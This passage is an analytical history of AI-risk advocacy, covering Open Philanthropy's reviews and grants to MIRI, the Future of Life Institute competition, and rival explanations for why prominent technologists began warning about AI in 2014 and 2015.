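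In his published reply, Yudkowsky argued that making a tool safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe. He also thought it unfair to fault the institute for not having already answered this idea, since nearly every expert had a different "obvious" solution. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might still build an agent.

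Muehlhauser's point is good because it holds even if tools are perfectly safe, but Karnofsky had anticipated it. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent would be unlikely to slow down and use the institute's safety theory, so the world would need ways to stop such people. If he was right, the danger from such a programmer is a better argument for warning governments than for proving theorems.

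Karnofsky also criticised the institute's advocacy. Because the institute wanted to raise awareness of AI risk, he took its failure to publish clear arguments as a sign of poor general competence. He found its endorsements unimpressive too. After watching Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil speak at Singularity Summits, he concluded that both probably disagreed with the institute's main views and might support it because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology in general. This makes Thiel's early gifts weaker evidence that the institute had persuaded him of the danger.

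Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. When he became director and phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had asked for their advice before.

But he defended the years of movement-building. A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted people who cared about AI risk, and the institute could find neither without first building a movement. He believed that Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter story had raised more awareness than precise academic papers normally would, though he offered only his impression as evidence.

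Karnofsky replied that a broad mission raises the standard an organisation should meet. If a group promises a theory of safe goals, donors can check whether it delivers one and compare it with rivals. If it promises to reduce AI risk in general, and for now is building a community, donors have much less to check, so they should want stronger evidence that the people running it are exceptional. He had enjoyed the essays, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think they were enough evidence of that.

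This rule sensibly guards against groups that answer criticism of their research by pointing to their outreach, or criticism of their outreach by pointing to their research. But Karnofsky applied it by asking how impressive he found the outreach, when he should have asked how it had affected its audience. He was part of that audience. Two years earlier he had credited the institute's circle with what he knew about the subject, and he was about to build one of the largest funders of work on it.

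### The 2013 strategy meeting

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student there in computer science (MIRI, 2014). In the published transcript, Karnofsky opens by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was doing or why (MIRI, 2014).

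He wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a safe AI itself or publish work for others to use, whether its technical problems were worth solving, and whether it was attracting the right people. On the last question, Yudkowsky said MIRI was gathering people to do research, not people "who are going to be influential on someone else". He had little hope of handing safety results to a careless AI project 30 years later. Muehlhauser was more practical and hoped technical work would attract more capable people, who could then think about strategy too.

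Steinhardt argued that designing an AI to be safe from the start would take less technical work than adding safety later, but much more outreach, because someone would have to persuade developers to design it that way. MIRI believed in building safety in from the start. Unless it built the AI itself, its plan therefore depended heavily on persuading other people, even though it had just decided to do less outreach.

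Amodei asked about neural networks, which learn from data in ways their makers can't fully follow. He doubted that using one for vision would make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a learned vision system but much more nervous about learned systems that controlled how an AI modified itself.

In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's trouble with other researchers might come more from its culture and way of communicating than from the difficulty of its argument. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt would have started the argument with badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar piece, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about the framing. A year after that conversation, the Future of Life Institute's open letter took a similarly mild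 approach, and thousands of people signed it.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its main causes and was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to judge, partly because few people outside MIRI did similar work, so it organised an unusually thorough review.

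MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. One was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, which means assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π should think it as likely to be a 3 as a 5.

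Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result, which it had not written up, confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

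The reviewers generally thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would do substantially better. This was a harsh verdict on an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the results were only part of its work. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly because some older work might have involved Christiano, who would then have been reviewing his own work.

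The advisers also doubted that the research would be useful even if it succeeded. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if developers reached transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

### Why MIRI got money anyway

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, and gave several reasons that did not depend on the quality of the five results:

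- MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support in recognition of this.
- It had inspired, helped or trained other people who now seemed to be doing useful work. It had also given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, another organisation Open Philanthropy funded.
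- A grant would increase the number of people working on AI risk. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic, and Open Philanthropy wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail.
- MIRI's research might improve, especially since some staff had begun to work on machine learning.
- It shared Open Philanthropy's values, worked only on this problem and could use more money immediately.
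- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.

Open Philanthropy also thought it might be wrong about the research, and saw great value in supporting MIRI if so.

The first two reasons are based on MIRI's past advocacy and recruitment, which Open Philanthropy took as signs that MIRI would have more good effects that nobody could predict. This evidence was reasonable but not very strong, because MIRI had won its early influence through essays, conferences and a blog, while the new money would mostly pay for mathematics.

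In the review, Open Philanthropy also said it believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Other researchers avoided safety research because they feared being associated with MIRI. Some staff had also behaved unprofessionally, which carried similar risks.

Steinhardt had warned Muehlhauser about much the same thing more than two years earlier. Because he was also one of the advisers, his warning and the charge are not fully independent. Open Philanthropy published no examples and no estimate of how many researchers MIRI had put off. If MIRI had driven away more good researchers than it attracted, its early work on alignment might have deserved less credit than the grant implied.

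### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Nate Soares what he expected them to say. Soares published his forecasts, made quickly and with low confidence, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The figures below are his estimated chances that an outside reviewer would call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

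| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not an important result |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Not an important result; one reviewer found problems in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

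Soares correctly predicted the general reception, but not every detail. He had given the paper that impressed its outside reviewer only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. One reviewer could not confirm the main result of the paper on online learning but suspected that its proof could be repaired. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted corrections.

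MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence against the research. Suppose valuable work gets a good review 20% of the time, as Soares forecast for "Inductive Coherence", and worthless work gets one 5% of the time. Each lukewarm or bad review then multiplies the odds that the work is valuable by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. Six such reviews would cut the odds to about a third if they were independent, but reviews of the same paper are not fully independent, so they would probably cut the odds by less.

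But a group doing worthless research could give the same warning as MIRI and be just as right. The warning gave donors a reason not to give up on MIRI's research, but no positive reason to fund it.

In his replies, Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a thorough theory of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. One reviewer had called MIRI's researchers smart but without "real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI chose problems that didn't fit any established field because nobody else was likely to work on them.

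Yudkowsky had given a more surprising defence before the reviews, using the example of an AI's off switch. Researchers had tried to design goals that would leave an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch. The first proposal failed completely, but he counted it as a lot of progress because a student who knows about it understands that the problem is unsolved. He expected "the battle for the hearts of future grad students" to depend on simple ideas like this, and most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see them.

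On this view, much of the value of MIRI's research came from influencing other researchers, and asking professors whether the proofs were hard would not measure that influence. A better test is whether other people took up MIRI's problems, and some did. Dewey observed in 2017 that Stuart Russell had made alignment a central theme of his work. Researchers at Russell's Berkeley centre were publishing papers on how to specify human values and how to make an AI accept correction, both topics that MIRI had proposed. MIRI seems to have been better at choosing problems for other people than at solving its own, since the highly theoretical work in the review had far fewer admirers.

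### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy had expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. Instead it soon committed $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy attributed the change mainly to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, the fifth result of 2016. That work combined the methods of two of the weaker papers into a single way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with that background who was nearly as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments were still unfavorable, but Open Philanthropy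 now had more confidence that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

One enthusiastic review is a narrow basis for such a large increase, since funders who keep consulting experts will eventually find one who likes almost anything. But this reviewer was assessing a new and better result, and Open Philanthropy did not need a consensus because it was looking for a small chance of a very large benefit.

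In 2017 Dewey gave about a 20% probability that MIRI's theoretical approach would significantly help researchers build safe AI, if they developed it fully and did little other alignment research. He reduced this to about 10% because he thought other approaches would probably make it unnecessary. He also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety to come from training more people who understood both machine learning and the risks. He rated MIRI's approach below the alternatives on that measure because so few AI researchers supported it.

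Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy's opinions seem to have mattered to other donors. Near the end of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, soon after the critical review, they had given MIRI about $1.02 million that year, but it had planned on $1.6 million to $2 million. The review may have discouraged some donors, but others may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would now fund MIRI, and some may have been waiting for the deadline.

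After the 2016 review, a sceptical donor bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next verdict on MIRI's research would be more favourable. The sceptic lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

### The Future of Life Institute grant

Open Philanthropy had weighed research against influence more openly in August 2015, when it gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute. After the Puerto Rico conference, the institute invited researchers to apply for $6 million of Elon Musk's gift, and nearly 300 did. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), staff read first-round applications with help from Amodei and decided that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals.

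Open Philanthropy expected its grant to produce research from the extra projects and "less tangible benefits" from supporting the first formal competition for funding in AI safety. Talented academics might lose interest in the subject if the institute rejected them for lack of money, while a well-run competition might encourage them and their colleagues to stay.

Open Philanthropy also asked what would have happened without the grant. The extra projects would almost certainly have received nothing from this competition, though some would probably have found money elsewhere. The chance of other funding reduced the grant's likely effect on research, but it did not concern Open Philanthropy much, because Open Philanthropy also wanted the competition as a whole to succeed.

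The argument is plausible, but Open Philanthropy did not examine the less tangible benefits in the same way. It did not estimate how many academics would have abandoned AI safety after a rejection. It planned to follow the projects' publications and conference presentations, but those measure research rather than the less tangible benefits. It reported some signs that the competition may have put people off. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat underrepresented among the winners. Open Philanthropy thought that grants too small for the effort of applying may have contributed to both, but it did not get the chance to ask the applicants why they withdrew.

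Open Philanthropy also disclosed its staff's personal ties in the field. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dewey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped run the competition and was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead. A year later, Beckstead and Dewey led the review of MIRI. Their harsh verdict suggests that friendship did not make them lenient about MIRI's papers, but it could more easily have affected their views of MIRI's influence, which they judged partly from what they and their friends had seen.

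### The size of the influence

Open Philanthropy avoided the mistakes that donors most often make with groups like MIRI. It judged MIRI's theorems separately from its fame, and did not conclude from weak papers that MIRI had achieved nothing. It asked MIRI for predictions and published criticism of MIRI while funding it. It also took into account the damage done by advocacy, which advocates rarely do.

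Open Philanthropy never estimated how large MIRI's influence was. Dewey did, after much hesitation, put a 10% probability on MIRI's theoretical research being useful, but Open Philanthropy published no comparable figure for how many researchers MIRI had recruited or put off, or for how much sooner anyone had begun to work on alignment because of it.

The size of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI is the closest thing to an estimate of how much the funder valued MIRI's impact beyond research. Open Philanthropy wrote that $500,000 was similar to what it expected to give fairly strong academic researchers, and that MIRI's research alone was not worth as much as theirs. MIRI's "other positive impact" made up a substantial part of the difference. Open Philanthropy therefore valued that impact at less than $500,000 a year, but the exact amount can't be determined because the grant also reflected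 hopes for better research and paid for staff time.

One of MIRI's largest effects may have been on Open Philanthropy. In the background to the 2016 review, Open Philanthropy mentions that conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a priority. It does not list this influence among its reasons for the grant.

In 2015 and 2016 Open Philanthropy committed about $7.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and Russell's new centre at Berkeley, or $3.6 million a year. If talking to MIRI led Open Philanthropy to start the whole programme a year earlier, the field gained roughly an extra year of such funding. Even with only a 20% chance of that effect, a rough estimate of the expected gain is $720,000, more than its 2016 grant to MIRI. The value of that money would depend on the work it paid for, and Open Philanthropy might have reached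 the same decision just as soon after reading Bostrom.

Karnofsky and his colleagues were better placed than anyone to improve on this guess. They could have recorded when they thought they would have taken up AI risk without MIRI. They were also in touch with many of the field's researchers. They could have asked the people they funded what first interested them in the subject, and asked those who avoided it whether MIRI was the reason.

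## Other explanations for the spread

Open Philanthropy might have taken up AI risk just as soon if nobody there had ever spoken to MIRI, and the same could be true of Musk, Gates and Altman. When these three began to warn the public, AI was improving quickly, rich people who already feared it were telling their friends, and some companies stood to gain from describing their work as dangerously powerful. Each of these factors could have spread the AI-risk argument without much help from advocates, and each should have left different evidence.

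| If the main cause was | The first to worry should be | They should start | Their reasons should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | People who met the groups or read their work | Soon after that contact, even if AI had hardly changed | The arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
| Technical progress | Researchers and investors who saw new systems early | Soon after an impressive result | What the systems had just done |
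| Money and close networks | Friends, employees and grantees of people already worried | After a friend changed their mind or a grant became available | Whatever their circle already believed |
| Company interest | Executives with AI to sell | Once they had a company to promote | The power of their own products |

### When newspapers began to report the fear

The best long-term record of the fear of losing control of AI comes from *The New York Times*. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz collected the more than three million articles the newspaper had published since January 1986. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people online to label each one. The labels recorded how hopeful the paragraph was and which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was "loss of control".

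Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. The share that mentioned loss of control also rose, to more than three times its 1980s level. Hopeful articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

Fast and Horvitz based the trend on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. To keep even that many, they counted a mention if just one of the three people labeling it saw the fear. When they checked this rule on mentions of military AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They also trained a program to spot the fear in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise. This gives the trend some support, although Reddit users spend much of their time discussing the news.

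Coverage of AI took off about three years before the image-recognition result of 2012 and almost five before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so neither started it. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but mention a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz had chaired the project that included the meeting with Bart Selman, so he had a reason to remember it. The meeting still complicates the case that advocates spread these arguments, because it shows that by 2009 senior AI researchers were debating loss of control through their own professional association. Horvitz later served on the scientific committee for the Puerto Rico conference, and Selman spoke there.

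Yearly totals cannot show which event of 2014 mattered most, because they combine everything that happened that year. Google bought DeepMind in January, Bostrom's book came out that summer, and on 24 October, the date given in Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype*, Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Newspapers also report what famous people say. One of the 2015 articles that Fast and Horvitz quote is about why Musk and Hawking were worried, so part of the rise reflects the shift among technologists and can't have caused it.

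Studies of the general tone of AI coverage are less useful here, because a critical article may be about privacy or biased software rather than machines escaping control. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reviews several of these studies. Nguyen and Hekman found that four outlets grew more critical as AI coverage expanded in the 2010s, while Garvey and Maskal found that most coverage from 1956 to 2018 was positive. Both findings can be right if criticism grew from a low level.

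### Technical progress

In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, used a neural network to win a contest in labelling photographs. With five guesses at each picture, their program missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In December 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen and the score. It beat a human expert at three of them. Google bought DeepMind a month later.

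The public warnings began within months, as one would expect if progress caused them. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. Concern also rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the people working on AI safety, said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that many sceptics on the fringes of those circles suddenly became very concerned. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the language of warning took up a much larger share of news coverage after the release, and that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" without explaining what was at risk. That rise had more than one cause, because the letter calling for a pause and the statement about extinction both appeared within six months of ChatGPT.

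This explanation fits Hinton least well. He helped build the system that started the boom, so if the 2012 result was frightening in itself, he should have been among the first to say so. But he waited until May 2023 to announce that he was leaving Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Gates and Hawking, who had far less contact with the technology, had spoken up eight or nine years earlier.

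Progress in AI also doesn't explain why people worried about this danger in particular. Someone impressed by the Atari program might have worried about jobs, weapons or surveillance, and fears about jobs did become much more common in *The New York Times*. Altman instead wrote about a machine that kills people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. That argument was in Bostrom's book, which Altman had just read.

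IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and received heavy newspaper coverage, but it did not lead a series of famous technologists to warn of human extinction. The comparison is imperfect, since Deep Blue could only play chess and the systems of 2012 and 2013 could learn. Between 2000 and 2012, advocates had little impressive AI to point to, and they won over few prominent people besides Thiel and Tallinn. AI progress and advocacy seem to have persuaded more people together than either did alone.

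Technical progress and advocacy are not entirely separate causes. As far as anyone knows, advocates played no part in the Toronto result, but Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to their first big investor. If that introduction helped DeepMind build its Atari system sooner, some of the technical progress that alarmed people in 2014 resulted from advocacy.

### Money and close networks

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, is the most detailed study of how money and personal ties spread concern about AI. The researchers began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to causes popular with effective altruists. Ahmed told Overthink that they first looked at whom his FTX Future Fund was paying. They then examined four of the community's activities.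 Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, lists these as web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that it observes how a group lives and works.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The groups included effective altruists, students of existential risk, and longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly. The study opens with an imagined student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and takes a job building language models to make them safer. She eventually notices that the community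 that shaped her decisions is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

Members of the small AI-risk community mostly came from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. They often published on forums without peer review and built quickly on one another's posts. They then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they spread the community's ideas to people who had never heard of it.

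Some people joined without being persuaded. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with several critics of the field, Ahmed described computer science professors who accepted grants that freed them from a term's teaching and never asked what the donor believed. Others told her that they did not agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but really liked the community. Counting such people as converts would overstate how persuasive the argument was. Ahmed had also seen forum posts that advised people not to mention their links to effective altruism. If many people followed that advice, outsiders will have mistaken one group for several independent voices.

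The study explains the field's growth in the 2020s better than it explains the warnings of 2014 and 2015. Ahmed said that the community was not very big even when she and her colleagues started. In 2014 there was hardly any money to attract anyone. MIRI raised about $1.2 million that year, and Musk gave his $10 million only after he had begun warning people. A grant would not have tempted Musk or Gates either. Money is a more likely motive for some of the nearly 300 researchers who applied for a share of Musk's gift in 2015.

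FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its Future Fund vanished. Ahmed recalled asking her colleagues why their study would still be worth reading if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead, so it evidently did not depend on one patron. But its growth shows little about how much money mattered, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the month FTX collapsed and other donors stayed. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

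The article's criticisms are more striking because Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. It describes researchers, funders and company employees in a few cities who share offices, friends and partners, and can mistake agreement for truth. But it also points out that these people worked almost alone for close to a decade. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed them as "very fringe". People whom others ignore tend to spend time with each other, so their closeness may be a result of their belief in AI risk as well as a reason for it.

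Personal ties were important in 2014 and 2015. Musk met Hassabis at a conference run by Thiel's fund, and Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico meeting that impressed Musk. But someone had to introduce the argument to these networks, and the Singularity Summits were held partly to create such ties. For the early converts, advocacy worked mostly through friendship. Personal ties are a separate explanation only for people who went along with their friends, or took the money, without being convinced.

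### The critics who blame an ideology

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute much more influence to the advocates' circle, and condemn it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces their 2024 paper by asking how AGI became such an important goal. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think it reached Silicon Valley through seven related movements whose initials form "TESCREAL", including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, the people building AGI have inherited many of the eugenicists' prejudices and talk about safety to avoid being held accountable. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers know how to make those safe.

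Torres, who belonged to this world for ten years, told Hendrix that the profit motive was at most half of the reason the leading AI companies exist. Torres and Gebru believe that without these ideologies, people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today.

That is a bolder claim about the advocates' influence than MIRI made when it was raising money. Someone who wants to blame a movement, as Torres does, has as much reason to exaggerate its power as someone raising money for it. The label also covers Kurzweil and Vinge, so Torres could be right about the ideology's influence even if MIRI had little effect.

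The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) gives a milder account in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. He writes that people worked out these hopes and fears long before anyone built the models, and that believers then persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to act. He thinks most of them are no more hypocritical than anyone else. He compares them to the Calvinists in Max Weber's history of capitalism, whose fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped finance the modern economy.

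In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that people who disagree bitterly about AI can share unusual premises. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI will largely determine humanity's future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the dispute is really about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten human extinction within thirty years will make it a priority, whatever their philosophy.

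Brennan is probably right about the early converts. Tallinn had compared himself to a dying patient, who would want a cure without needing a theory about future generations. Even if the idea of superintelligence has disreputable origins in the history of eugenics, that history doesn't explain how the idea reached Musk or Gates, or why it reached them in 2014.

AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, made a different case against longtermism and effective altruism. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to three habits of thought:

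- Treating AGI as inevitable, when people could choose not to build it.
- Giving precise probabilities for things nobody can measure. If someone multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, no present injustice can compete.
- Presenting the result as neutral because everyone opposes extinction, although the calculation leaves out rights and dignity.

The first two objections have good replies. Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide ban would make no sense if he thought AGI was inevitable. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. The third objection is stronger, but it concerns how much weight to give the risk, and most technologists who voiced alarm in 2014 and 2015 did not calculate this.

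Loi and colleagues also describe how the ideas reached politicians. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. They take this as proof of a direct channel of influence, but it proves only that Katz had access to the senator, not that he changed Heinrich's mind or that Heinrich got the role because of Katz.

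### Company interest

The strongest version of this explanation is that AI executives made up the danger to promote their products. AlgorithmWatch comes close to this claim in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. According to the article, American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the May 2023 statement on extinction. She then praised the companies' voluntary rules, and a few months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

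*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways companies can benefit from talk of extinction. Such talk makes their technology sound powerful, which attracts investors. It also makes executives look like the only people who can advise a frightened government, and it draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Academics who sincerely fear AI may therefore help the companies without meaning to.

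AI executives did not invent the idea that AI is dangerous, because it predates their companies. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (2026), Katja Grace compares her own memories with the companies' founding dates. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why she should spend her life on AI risk. In 2009, still unconvinced, she went to stay with people who worried about it and found about twenty of them in the area south of San Francisco. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Grace later worked for MIRI, so she is not a neutral witness, but public records confirm the important dates. Good and Vinge had published the main ideas long before any of these companies existed.

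Grace's readers pointed out that executives can use an argument they did not invent. One commented that talk of danger is convenient because it implies that AI will be enormously valuable without sounding like a boast, and argued that most AI executives would avoid such talk if it only hurt business. The same reader also offered an innocent explanation, that people who think AI will change everything are more likely to start AI companies. Krueger told Canada's parliament much the same, according to openparliament.ca. He called the idea of a publicity stunt "demonstrably false", but allowed that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

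There is good evidence that some founders profited from the argument. DeepMind's founders put it to investors who shared the worry, and OpenAI needed a mission that would attract frightened researchers. It is harder to show that talk of extinction brought in much money from the wider market. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that warnings caused this. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increased worry more simply. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the harm their products did. This comparison is fair, although Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in defending the advocates.

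Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, dismissed warnings about AI risk as speculative. If fear helped every AI company's sales, Meta should have encouraged it too. Perhaps fear helps only companies with a reputation for being careful. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for a company admitting that the technology could be catastrophic, then presenting itself as the one that should build it. The tactic can also backfire. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes executives who signed the 2023 statement and now seem baffled that the public believes them.

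Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge on their book's website, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They argue that executives' motives have no bearing on the behavior of smart machines. That is true, but motives affect how much to trust an executive's opinion. A warning from someone who profits from it is weaker evidence than the same warning from Gates in 2015.

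### Testing the explanations on 2014 and 2015

The shift that needs explaining began in June 2014, when Musk spoke to CNBC, and was complete by December 2015, when he and Altman announced OpenAI. In between, Hawking, Gates and Altman all voiced alarm, and Musk paid for research.

Advocacy can explain people's warnings about AI only if it reached them before they spoke, which is a hoop test. Altman's case passes easily, because in his two posts on the subject he praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thanked MIRI's director for reading drafts. Musk began his warnings before the book came out, so his case passes only for the narrower claim that the book shaped his later warnings. The vocabulary he borrowed suggests that it did.

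Company interest is a poor explanation for nearly all of the prominent warnings. Hawking had nothing to sell, Gates no longer ran Microsoft, and Altman had no AI company when he wrote his posts. Musk had lost his stake in DeepMind. His car company was starting to sell driver-assistance software, but a speech comparing AI to summoning a demon was a poor way to advertise it. DeepMind's founders did have a company to promote, but they did little of the public warning.

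Technical progress as an explanation passes the test for everyone, so the test is of little use here. All the well-informed people in Silicon Valley knew about the new systems in 2014, including those who weren't worried. Page could see DeepMind's work from inside Google, which had bought it, and he still rejected the AI-risk argument.

The evidence that comes closest to proving that advocacy groups spread the concern is Tallinn's statement that the Singularity Institute brought the problem to his attention, but he made it in 2011 and it concerns only him. Altman's posts are nearly as strong, since they show where he found his reasoning, though not whether he would have worried without it. Musk's remark to CNBC supports a different explanation, because it connects his worry to a company whose progress he was watching.

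No single piece of evidence both confirms that advocacy spread the arguments and rules out the other explanations. Such evidence would require technologists who had seen the new systems but had never encountered the AI-risk argument. If they had started to warn about extinction at about the same time as Musk, the advocates would deserve little credit for the spread. Nobody seems to have looked for such people, and by 2015 they would have been hard to find.

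Advocacy, technical progress and personal networks can all help explain the spread, even in one person's case. Musk, for example, met Hassabis through Thiel's fund, watched DeepMind's progress and read Bostrom. If he would have stayed quiet had any one of these been missing, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of his concern. From 2015 onwards, company interest can also help explain why founders kept repeating an argument they already believed. The only claim that conflicts with the others is that executives invented the danger.

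### How much sooner the shift came

The speed-up is how much later prominent technologists would have started worrying without the advocates. The calculation below uses January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference, as the actual date of the shift and covers three possible delays.

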